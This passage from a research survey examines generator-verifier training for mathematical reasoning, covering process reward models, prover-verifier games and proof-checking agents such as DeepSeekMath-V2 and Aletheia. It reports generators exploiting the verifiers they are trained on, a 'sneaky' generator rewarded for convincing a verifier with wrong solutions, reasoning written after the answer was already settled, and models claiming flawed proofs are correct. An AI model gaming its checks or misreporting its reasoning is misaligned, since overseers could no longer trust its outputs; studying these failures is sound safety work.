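Most of the protection comes from restricting when the PRM applies. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over the answer check of about 20% for this generator and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6.

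Agrawal and colleagues also scored the solutions with Math-Shepherd, a second PRM not used in training. On a set of hard problems, solutions from the generator trained only on the Qwen PRM's scores received 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. Solutions from the *VeriGate* generator received 0.20 and 0.14. A verifier kept out of training can therefore reveal when a generator has exploited the verifier it was trained on. Agrawal and colleagues also take these scores as a sign of better reasoning, which is less certain, because Math-Shepherd was trained on continuation labels, which don't measure validity directly, and both generators got fewer than 2% of the answers right.

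*VeriGate* also does not penalise solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. If candidate B appears in a group with some wrong answers, it receives the same positive advantage as A. If all the answers are right, both receive zero advantage. The PRM cannot lower B's score, because it is applied only to groups with no right answers.

A stricter combination rewards a solution only if it passes both checks, as one of the rewards tested for *PRIME* did. The earlier process verifier accepts 90% of valid solutions and 50% of flawed-correct ones. Adding an answer check to it would make 84% of the accepted solutions valid on the easy problem and 47% on the hard one, compared with 75% and 33% for the answer check alone. An empty sentence would earn nothing, since it contains no answer. The generator could still learn to write the flawed-correct solutions that the verifier passes,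 and the 50% would then rise during training. The method also requires known answers, so it can be used on training problems but not on the questions people need answered.

### Strict verifiers and verifiers trained on deception

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend making a verifier strict if it can't be accurate. In their first set of runs, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrated them, for the same amount of misranking. A model can easily exploit an overrating verifier, for example by padding, while an underrating verifier mostly wastes good examples. Overrating was also more harmful in their second set of runs, but the estimated ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

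A strict verifier can still do harm. One that randomly misread 15% of the features underrated explanations on average, and training on it still lowered true quality to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. Verifiers with one rule missing from their copy of the policy underrated explanations by more than 0.3, yet the models trained on them ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact reward. These verifiers scored everything too low but kept nearly the right order, and GRPO depends mainly on the order. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a GSM8K experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), in which randomly rejecting right answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. The argument for strictness is stronger when the verifier only selects, because wrongly rejecting a solution then usually just means another attempt.

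Another approach is to train the verifier on solutions written to deceive it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this on grade-school word problems, with a large generator and a much smaller verifier. The generator earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. After each round, the verifier trains on the new solutions from both roles, and the generator then has to find new ways to convince it.

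Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to check. People who had taken no part in the training, working under time pressure, became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as it progressed and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful generator was somewhat less accurate than one trained only to get right answers.

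The game extends the verifier's training to solutions that an optimising generator would find, which ordinary training sets lack. But it counts a solution as incorrect only if the answer is wrong. The sneaky generator therefore gets no reward for candidate B, and if the helpful generator writes B, the verifier learns to accept it. A different version of the game could reward the sneaky generator for reaching the right answer through a flawed derivation. Someone would then have to confirm that each derivation was flawed, which can't be done by checking the answer.

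## Whether an accepted answer was produced by its stated reasoning

Even if every derivation were checked and the verifier accepted only valid ones, the generator could have determined its answer before writing the derivation, in which case the answer would not causally depend on it.

### Identical texts with different histories

Two generators could both write candidate A, which divides 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4. One gets its answer from the division. The other retrieves 1/4 from memory as soon as it processes the problem, then adds the division because solutions normally show working.

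A verifier that reads only text computes its score *V*(*q*, *r*, *a*) from the question *q*, the derivation *r* and the answer *a*. All three are the same for both generators, so the score is too. The generators differ only in what they would have answered after a different derivation, which the text doesn't record. Better labels or a longer written check can't help the verifier tell them apart, because neither adds information about the generator.

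The text of a derivation can sometimes show that the answer did not come from it. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar et al., 2023) reproduces a model's solution to a problem about a man who sells Lego sets to buy video games. The model multiplies out the prices, reaches a total of $200, and then answers that he has 0 sets left, which does not follow from any of its steps. The correct answer is 2. But a valid derivation gives no such evidence, because its steps lead to the answer whether or not the generator followed them.

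*Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses the term "common cause" for cases where a belief the model already holds produces both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning is an explanation after the fact. Real models probably mix this kind of explaining with reasoning, since everything a model has written can influence its next word, so how much the answer depends on the stated reasoning is a matter of degree.

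A judge that labels faithfulness from the text has to infer whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. The judging prompt in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts a flawed derivation as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's reasoning, and counts reasoning written to explain a predetermined answer as unfaithful. An annotation prompt in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) allows a third label, "uncertain", for steps whose faithfulness cannot be determined from the text. Without outside evidence about the generator, "uncertain" is the safest label for any valid derivation.

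### What acceptance still guarantees

The reply to this argument is that it may not matter how the generator found the answer. A mathematician may believe a theorem for years before proving it, and the referee checks only the proof. A sound verifier can't accept a wrong answer, because no valid derivation leads to one.

The system's output depends on the derivation even if the generator's answer didn't. A sound verifier would reject candidate A if its derivation were broken, and the system would have to return another candidate or none. But if another candidate reaches 1/4 by a valid route, the system still returns 1/4. So the answer depends on at least one candidate having a valid derivation, but not on which candidate has it.

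We can compare the two positions using the easy problem from earlier, where 30 of 100 samples were valid and 10 were flawed-correct. Suppose they divide as follows.

| Derivation of 1/4 | Generator used it to get the answer | Generator had already settled on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (divides by 16) | 20 | 10 |
| Invalid (cancels the sixes) | 4 | 6 |

An answer check accepts all 40 answers, while a sound verifier accepts only the 30 in the top row. If the texts are identical, no text-only verifier can accept the 20 and reject the 10 beside them. The argument and the reply are both correct, because the argument is about the columns and the reply is about the rows.

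Any sample in the top row gives a valid justification for 1/4. The column shows whether the generator used the derivation it stated. This matters to a reader who wants to know whether the generator can simplify fractions it has never seen, since recalling 1/4 doesn't help with 323/1292. It also matters to an auditor, who learns more from the four samples that reached the answer by canceling the sixes than from the ten with a valid derivation the generator never used.

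The reply also depends on the verifier being sound, or nearly so. A generator that has settled on a wrong answer can only write an invalid derivation for it, but the process verifiers tested on PRMBench passed between 26% and 79% of wrong steps. With verifiers like these, it would be useful to know whether the generator started from the answer or from the problem.

Selection can indirectly change the share of right answers that the generator reached by using its derivation. In the table, the generator used its derivation in 24 of the 40 samples with the right answer (60%), and in 20 of the 30 that a sound verifier accepts (67%). But the four numbers in the table could equally have been 12, 18, 8 and 2, in which case selection would lower the share from 50% to 40%. This might happen if the generator recalls answers mainly to textbook problems, for which it can also recite a textbook derivation.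 Whether selection raises or lowers causal dependence is therefore an empirical question.

### Truncating the derivation

To measure how much an answer depends on its stated derivation, an experimenter has to intervene on the generator. One way is to cut the derivation short and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with most of the derivation missing, the answer didn't depend on the missing part.

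Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let the derivation have *T* tokens, and let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when forced to answer after the first *k* of them. The score compares each *p*ₖ with the probability after the full derivation, *p*_T, and averages the differences:

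$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A Bernoulli distribution has only two outcomes, which here are the eventual answer and any other answer. With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

Suppose a model solving the cyclist problem gives 4.8 with probability 0.1 throughout the first three-quarters of its derivation and 0.9 after that. Each early position contributes 0.37, so CIR is 0.28. If the probability of 4.8 is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0. But if the model works out 4.8 in the first tenth of the text and uses the rest to check it, CIR is 0.04, even though the answer came from the written reasoning. A low score therefore shows that most of the text made no difference to the answer, but not that the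 answer was settled before the derivation began.

Their other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures what a reader could get from the text. They delete the answer from the derivation and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A vague plan such as "apply the operations in order" scores 0 because the second model can't follow it without the question.

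SR does not measure validity. Candidate B's invalid instruction to strike out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 gives 1/4 with or without the question, so candidate B would get the maximum score. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a derivation can score well with steps missing.

### What answer rewards do to both scores

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. The tasks include geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and matrix manipulation. They used GRPO with 20,000 examples per task and based the reward only on the final answer.

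CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the derivation had almost no effect on the answer. These results show that answer rewards can't be relied on to make a model use its reasoning or state it clearly. They don't show that answer rewards generally destroy reasoning, since neither score fell on most tasks. Final scores depended partly on initial scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

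Some derivations degenerated completely. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, after training on the number-placement puzzle futoshiki, wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. Qwen2.5-3B became more accurate on matrix manipulation while its derivations shrank to general plans without any intermediate matrices.

If a model's written reasoning doesn't contribute to its answers, a model trained to answer without it should be just as accurate. Yu and colleagues tested this by training more copies of the models to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one score had ended higher, they were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is good evidence that the low scores reflect how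 the models solved the tasks, because it doesn't depend on interrupting a model partway through its text.

Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. SR declined on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The accuracy gain was clearly correlated with the change in SR (0.57) but not with the change in CIR (0.17, which could easily be chance).

The 50-point figure isn't a sharp boundary. Both scores also improved on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This result is the closest to the mathematical systems that most verifier research examines. It suggests that answer rewards strengthen causal dependence when a model can't get the answers any other way. How difficult the problems are for the model seems to matter more than the kind of reward.

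### Two remedies

One remedy is to train the model on good derivations first. For eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, then trained it with the usual answer rewards. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

| Example derivations | CIR | SR |
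|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. So at least on these tasks, the model could learn to use written reasoning, but it hadn't learned how from answer rewards alone.

The other remedy needs no examples and adds CIR or SR to the answer reward during training. Adding either one generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its derivation, so Yu and colleagues also measured a stricter version that removes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

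Neither reward requires the reasoning to be sound. A generator that always cancels matching digits and takes its answer from the result could earn full SR and a high CIR. These rewards would move samples from the right column of the 16/64 table to the left, but a verifier would still have to tell the rows apart.

All of these experiments trained the generator, so they don't measure the effect of best-of-N selection. Selection can't make a generator rely on a derivation it would otherwise have ignored.

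### The missing experiment on selection

No published study appears to have measured how much candid
answers causally depend on their stated reasoning, both before and after a learned verifier selects among them. The closest is *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026), which studied what happens to a measure of faithfulness when researchers keep only the solutions with correct answers, as some do.

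They gave models arithmetic problems built from a network of operations, then changed one intermediate value and posed the altered problem separately. A program worked out the new correct answer. A model complied if it gave that answer. Let *A* be 1 if the model complied and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 if its answer to the original problem was right. Keeping only the right answers changes the measured rate of compliance by

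$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}$$

This is algebra, so it holds for any acceptance rule. In the 16/64 table, where *A* means "used" and *C* means "valid", the covariance is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.75 gives the rise of about 7 points, from 60% to 67%.

For GLM-5.3, the model tested most, compliance was 50.7% over all 1,000 problems and 58.1% over those it had originally answered correctly. Compliance was also higher on originally correct problems for three other models, by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smallest differences could be due to chance. The number of operations that could be altered in a problem accounted for 43% of the GLM-5.3 gap, and the rest is unexplained.

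The experiment can't establish that an answer check favours solutions whose answers depend more causally on their stated reasoning, although the result fits that claim. The model solved the altered problem from scratch, so compliance and getting the original answer right both partly measure whether it can do the arithmetic. The two would be correlated even if no answer depended on its written derivation. The selection was also across different problems, whereas best-of-N chooses among candidates for the same problem.

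Pan and Pan also describe a hypothetical case in which selection reverses a comparison between two models. Their true compliance rates are 45% and 70%, but among right answers only, the rates are 50% and 31%. The reversal requires the models to take shortcuts, which Pan and Pan's detector did not find in the main runs.

An experiment on selection itself would need one generator, several hundred problems and perhaps 64 candidates for each problem. The researchers would truncate each candidate's derivation in one test and alter a step in another, and have the generator continue from there each time. Experts or a program would also mark each derivation as valid or invalid. The results would fill in all four cells of the table for each problem.

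The main comparison would be between the candidate the verifier chose and a random candidate with the same answer to the same problem, which holds difficulty constant. A second comparison, restricted to valid derivations, would show whether the verifier responds to any sign of dependence other than validity. The comparisons would also need to control for length. In one of the models that Yu and colleagues trained, CIR had a correlation of 0.7 with derivation length, so a verifier that simply favored long solutions would seem to be selecting for causal dependence. Including some problems with freshly generated numbers would limit recall of memorized answers.

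A verifier could also use the generator's internal activity, as *CLUE* (2025) does to rank 64 candidates. On the 2024 AIME, a vote among the 16 highest-ranked candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a vote among all 64. The argument about text-only verifiers doesn't apply here, because two generators that write the same text can have different internal activity. But these results count right answers, so they don't establish whether *CLUE* favours derivations that the generator used to reach its answers.

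*FACT-E* (2026) selects among candidates by checking whether each derivation supports its answer and then perturbing steps to see how they depend on one another. The perturbation could reveal something about the generator only if the generator itself processes the perturbed steps. If another model processes them, the test measures the dependence between steps in that model.

### Running the reasoning as a program

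Instead of measuring dependence, a designer can build it in by computing the answer from the written reasoning and nothing else. Lyu and colleagues do this in two stages. A language model translates the problem into a program with explanatory comments, and an ordinary interpreter or solver runs it. For the cyclist, the program might be:

```
hours_out  = 12 / 6
hours_back = 12 / 4
answer     = 24 / (hours_out + hours_back)
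```

The interpreter returns 4.8. Changing the 4 to a 3 makes it return 4, whatever the model may remember about average speeds.

When OpenAI's Codex model wrote the programs, the method beat ordinary written reasoning on most of ten datasets. The table shows some of the results, with one attempt per problem.

| Dataset | Ordinary written reasoning | Program run by a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
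| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

When Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the program and then predict its result instead of running it, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points to about 21.5%, close to the 19.6% Codex scored with no reasoning. Recalled answers therefore can't explain most of the method's success.

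Requiring the model to write a program can reduce accuracy, as the StrategyQA result shows. StrategyQA questions require facts more than calculation, and Codex had to express them in Datalog, a logic language that was probably rare in its training data. When the program failed on questions that ordinary reasoning answered correctly, 29% of the errors were syntax errors. On GSM8K, the program's advantage over ordinary reasoning shrank to two points when both methods took a majority vote over 40 samples.

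Running the program guarantees that the answer depends on it, but not that the program is valid. A program that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by deleting the sixes would still run and return the right answer. Lyu and colleagues had people check programs that gave right answers. The checkers judged over 90% fully correct for word problems but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, where the answer is always true or false. One program correctly answered a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great but relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

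A program can also contain only the line `answer = 4.8`. The interpreter's output then depends on the program, but the program only records what the model had already decided. Less obviously, a model could settle on 4.8 first and then look for a calculation that yields it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage, in which the model writes the program, remains opaque. Their method guarantees that the answer depends on the program, but it is still just as hard to tell from the text how the model came to write that program.

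### Errors in translation

The solver works on the translated problem, which may differ from the user's original. If the model misreads the return speed as 3 km/h, the program runs without error but gives the wrong answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic puzzles for a solver, therefore limits its guarantee to cases where the translation is correct.

More recent systems have the same weakness. *SymbolLKG* (2026) sends error messages back to the model until its code runs, and describes the result as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment. That description applies at most to the translated problem. Repeated repair removes code that crashes, but a program that contains the wrong value for a speed still runs, so it is never repaired.

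*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that models may make translation errors, and relaxes the logic when they do or when a question has no unique answer. For a yes-or-no question, its solver checks whether the translated facts are consistent with "yes" and then with "no". If they are consistent with both, they don't settle the question, possibly because the model left something out. The check can't detect a mistranslation that settles the question the wrong way.

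### Hiding the question from the reasoner

A system can also force reasoning in ordinary language to pass through its stated steps by hiding the question from every part that draws conclusions. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) presents such a system, which extends a method from *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022).

The system starts with a question and a list of relevant statements. A selection model reads both and chooses statements by number, so it can't make up new ones. An inference model sees only the chosen statements and writes what follows from them, and the system adds this conclusion to the list. A third model decides after each step whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If so, it picks the answer that best matches the conclusion without seeing the question, which it could otherwise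 answer from memory.

One example question is what would most reduce air traffic congestion at an airport. The selection model selects the statements that runways are pathways for planes and that airports have runways. The inference model then generates the conclusion that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for planes. The next step combines this conclusion with the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion to reach the answer "increasing the number of runways".

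To test whether the answers depended on this process, Creswell and Shanahan replaced the statements with ones from an unrelated problem. On a set of school science questions, their system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of a model trained to write a proof and then an answer, with access to the question throughout, fell less, from 64.6% to 30.0%. That model could often answer without any relevant statements, so its answers can't have depended entirely on its proofs. On a harder version with irrelevant statements mixed in, it also made up facts in 60% of problems, while Creswell and Shanahan's system did so in none.

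The restriction made long derivations harder. On logic problems that need five steps, the system got 38.4% right. Creswell and Shanahan then added a search guided by a learned verifier of partial derivations, which raised this to 63.4%. Each step takes several model calls, and the search multiplies that number. The method also needs someone to supply the relevant statements, which Creswell and Shanahan say is unlikely to happen in most real settings.

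Errors can still enter at two points. The inference model may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, particularly when the statements are unrelated. The search reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. The selection model does receive the question, so it may tend to select statements that lead to an answer it already assigns a high probability. If the inference step is sound, the selection model can at worst choose a one-sided set of premises, which is still a serious problem when the statements conflict.

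Both designs put nearly every sample in the left column of the 16/64 table, where the answer comes from the written reasoning. A sound verifier would keep only the top row. A system that combined such a design with a sound verifier would return valid derivations that were used to produce the answers. The remaining difficulty would be soundly checking whether the program or the premises faithfully represent a problem stated in ordinary language.

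## Generator-verifier systems at work on proofs and research mathematics

A problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion. Every candidate proof that √2 is irrational ends with that conclusion, whether or not its steps are valid, so an answer check would accept them all. In the earlier Bayes calculation, *w* would be zero because the generator writes only valid derivations and flawed ones with the same conclusion. A verifier then helps only if it accepts the valid ones more often than the flawed ones.

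Some research problems have answers that a program can test. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, assisted by Anthropic's model Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for the twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known, including 668 by 668. A program can quickly check that grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, regardless of how the grid was found. A proof in prose can be checked only by going through its steps.

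### Training a verifier for whole proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier and a generator for problems that require proofs. They collected 17,503 such problems from competitions, had a model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap 0.

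The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score *s*′. Its reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score. This reward has the same weakness as the filter Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used for written checks. A verifier gets the full reward for giving candidate C a score of 0 even if the fault it lists is invented, such as that half of 64 is not 32.

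Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to imitate those grades. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

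Those grades came from the meta-verifier, which had also been part of the training reward, so some of the rise could be verifier exploitation. The scores did not become more accurate, so ranking proofs by score would work no better than before. If the improvement is real, it benefits the generator, which can use an accurate fault report to repair a proof.

### Rewarding the generator for assessing itself

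Asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to claim the proof was correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding accurate self-assessment. If *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof and *s*′ is the generator's own, a correctly formatted response earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

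where *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. The table assumes a perfect grade.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault that the verifier has found than for denying it. But in the last row, where the proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier missed, a generator that admits the flaw gets 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect gets 1. The reward therefore trains the generator to agree with the verifier, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right.

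The verifier must therefore keep improving as the generator does. In each round, Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs and trained the verifier on them. By the last two rounds, they had replaced the human markers with an automatic procedure. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every report of a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped from the data.

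The meta-verifier reviews only reported faults, so it protects valid proofs from false objections. Repeating the check guards against missed flaws, but it can't help when the verifier misses a flaw every time. The majority votes in *ScalePRM* have the same limit. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgement, but they give no figure when describing the procedure.

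### Sixty-four checks and a human marker

The system uses one model both to write proofs and to check them. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 checks of each. It keeps the proofs with the highest average scores. For each of these, it picks eight checks, preferably ones that found faults, and uses each check to write a separate revision of the proof. It stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks.

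Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

Shao and colleagues report that all the fully solved problems passed the 64 checks, and that on the others the generator typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a learned verifier can certify competition proofs, and that training against one doesn't have to end in the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw with a fixed process reward model. But the sample is small. Even if experts had found no flaw in any of 20 accepted proofs, the true share of flawed proofs among those accepted could be as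 high as about 14%.

Running 64 checks instead of one helps much more with some flaws than with others. All 64 would miss a flaw in only about one in 850 proofs if each check had an independent 10% chance of catching it. But if the model overlooks the flaw when checking for the same reason it did when writing, every check will miss it. The competition results don't show how much checking contributed beyond a strong generator with a great deal of computing time, because the experts marked only the proofs that the full system chose.

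*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier, simpler pipeline that repeatedly checks and refines proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems, far more than those models solved on their own. So the loop helps to produce valid proofs, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of refining. It also doesn't show what share of the accepted proofs are sound.

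### What gets in without a completeness check

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared the style of proofs by different models in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* and, in the process, measured what happens when nobody filters out invalid proofs. The 382 competition problems they used have known answers, but the models had to justify their answers in full. The open model GPT-OSS-120B checked first that the answer was right, then that the proof was complete, meaning that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

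GPT-OSS-120B also compared the accepted proofs on how little calculation they needed and how easy they were to follow, and a strong reasoning model measured their conciseness by shortening them as far as it could. When Petrov and colleagues repeated the comparison with all solutions included, the five most accurate models did worse in 18 of 20 ratings, while the other eight did better in 26 of 32. Step-3.5-Flash, which had solved only about a third of the problems, rose to first place for avoiding heavy calculation. Its incorrect solutions were often broad arguments that skipped the difficult part. Requiring a correct answer but allowing incomplete justifications distorted the ratings in a similar way.

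Leaving out the hardest part of a proof makes it shorter and easier to read, so a verifier that scores proofs partly on readability will favour some proofs because of their gaps. When strongly instructed to be concise, models also skipped essential steps or asserted them without proof, which lowered the share of solutions that passed both checks by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and by 31.7 points for the worst-affected model.

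The comparison shows which errors the completeness check removes, but it shows less about the errors the check misses. On 200 solutions, the filter was right 93.5% of the time, so it made 13 mistakes. If it accepted 100 of them, between 87% and 100% of the accepted solutions would be sound, depending on how many of the mistakes were acceptances. Petrov and colleagues found the mistakes by comparing the filter with GPT-5.4 and settling the disagreements by hand, so when both models overlooked a gap, the filter's verdict counted as correct. The filter's task was also easier than it would be on an open problem because the answers were known.

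### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

A verifier would be most useful on open problems, since nobody has a solution for comparison. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. According to InfoQ (2026), its generator proposes the steps of a solution, its verifier looks for flaws in them, and its reviser repairs those flaws. Aletheia can also search the web to check results it cites. The three parts communicate in ordinary language, and the system can return no solution if it finds none that passes.

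In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in an online database. They followed the mathematician Terence Tao's advice to publish the full count of failures as well as successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
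| Passed solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 graded solutions, 137 were fundamentally flawed, so P(valid | accepted) was about 31.5%. This figure is approximate because many of the initial graders worked quickly and were not experts in the relevant field.

Nobody graded Aletheia's work on the 488 problems for which it returned nothing it considered potentially correct, so it is uncertain how much the verifier helped. If all of that work was invalid, about 9% of the 700 attempts were valid and selection raised that share about three and a half times, but the gain was smaller if some of the rejected work was valid. In both cases, at least 22% of the invalid attempts passed. The verifier was still useful to a small team of experts because it cut the number of solutions they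 had to read from 700 to 212.

Fifty of the 63 correct solutions answered a different question from the one Erdős intended. Some database entries omitted a condition, and in other cases Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the database's conventions. The verifier had the same wording as the generator and no better way to work out the intended question.

Accepted solutions with a sound central argument also contained smaller errors. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the researchers couldn't find. A 1998 paper contains a similar theorem with different exponents, and the proof works with those exponents. On problem 1040, Aletheia answered one part correctly and gave an invalid argument for the other. The published solution includes only the correct part. A marker could count such an output as valid or invalid, depending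 on whether they judge the whole text or only the part worth keeping.

The study also touches on causal dependence. Aletheia produced three correct solutions that mathematicians later found in the literature. Feng and colleagues searched its reasoning logs and found no sign of direct copying, but they couldn't rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". A verifier that reads only the proof can't detect whether the model recalled it, just as it couldn't detect that the 1/4 was recalled.

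### A flawed proof that passed every automatic check

First Proof is a set of ten questions that eleven mathematicians had answered in their own research but not yet published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and their solutions eight days later. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the Aletheia agent, A and B, on different underlying models. They then prompted Gemini to review each solution line by line, repair it if possible, and reject it if not. Outside and in-house mathematicians judged the remaining solutions.

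| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

The team counts six problems as solved by Aletheia because at least one version of the agent got each one right. But people chose the better solution of each pair after reading both. Counted individually, 9 of the 12 accepted solutions (75%) were correct. That is far above the 31.5% on the Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues had improved the agent in between, but these problems were also better posed and all had known proofs, so the improvement may not explain the whole difference.

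Version A's proof for problem 7 is a clear example of a flawed proof being accepted. It depends on a claim about the Euler characteristic, which for a simple solid is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The symmetry that sends every point of the cube's surface to the opposite point leaves no point in place, so it pairs off the corners, edges and faces, and the total must be even. The proof applied the same reasoning to the shapes in problem 7, but without the finiteness conditions that the argument needs. The creators of First Proof had noted this fallacy in their comments on the problem.

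Aletheia's verifier passed the proof. The final review judged it fixable and produced a revised version, which still contained the fallacy. Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computing as any problem the team had tried before, partly because the generator needed many more exchanges with the verifier before its proof passed. More revisions give a flawed proof more chances to pass, just as drawing more candidates does. One case can't establish that this is why the flawed proof passed, since hard problems also produce more errors to begin with, and version B's proof of the same problem was correct.

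The final review also missed simpler faults. Its prompt required a check that every citation gives a precise statement number, and allowed the verdict "correct" only for proofs that need no changes. The review gave that verdict to 10 of the 12 solutions, yet Feng and colleagues concede that many of their solutions don't meet the citation rule.

None of the seven experts found an error in version B's argument for problem 8, but most thought that two of its steps were sketchy. Five considered the proof publishable after minor revisions, and two considered it incomplete. Labels cannot teach a verifier exactly how much a proof may leave to the reader when specialists disagree about it.

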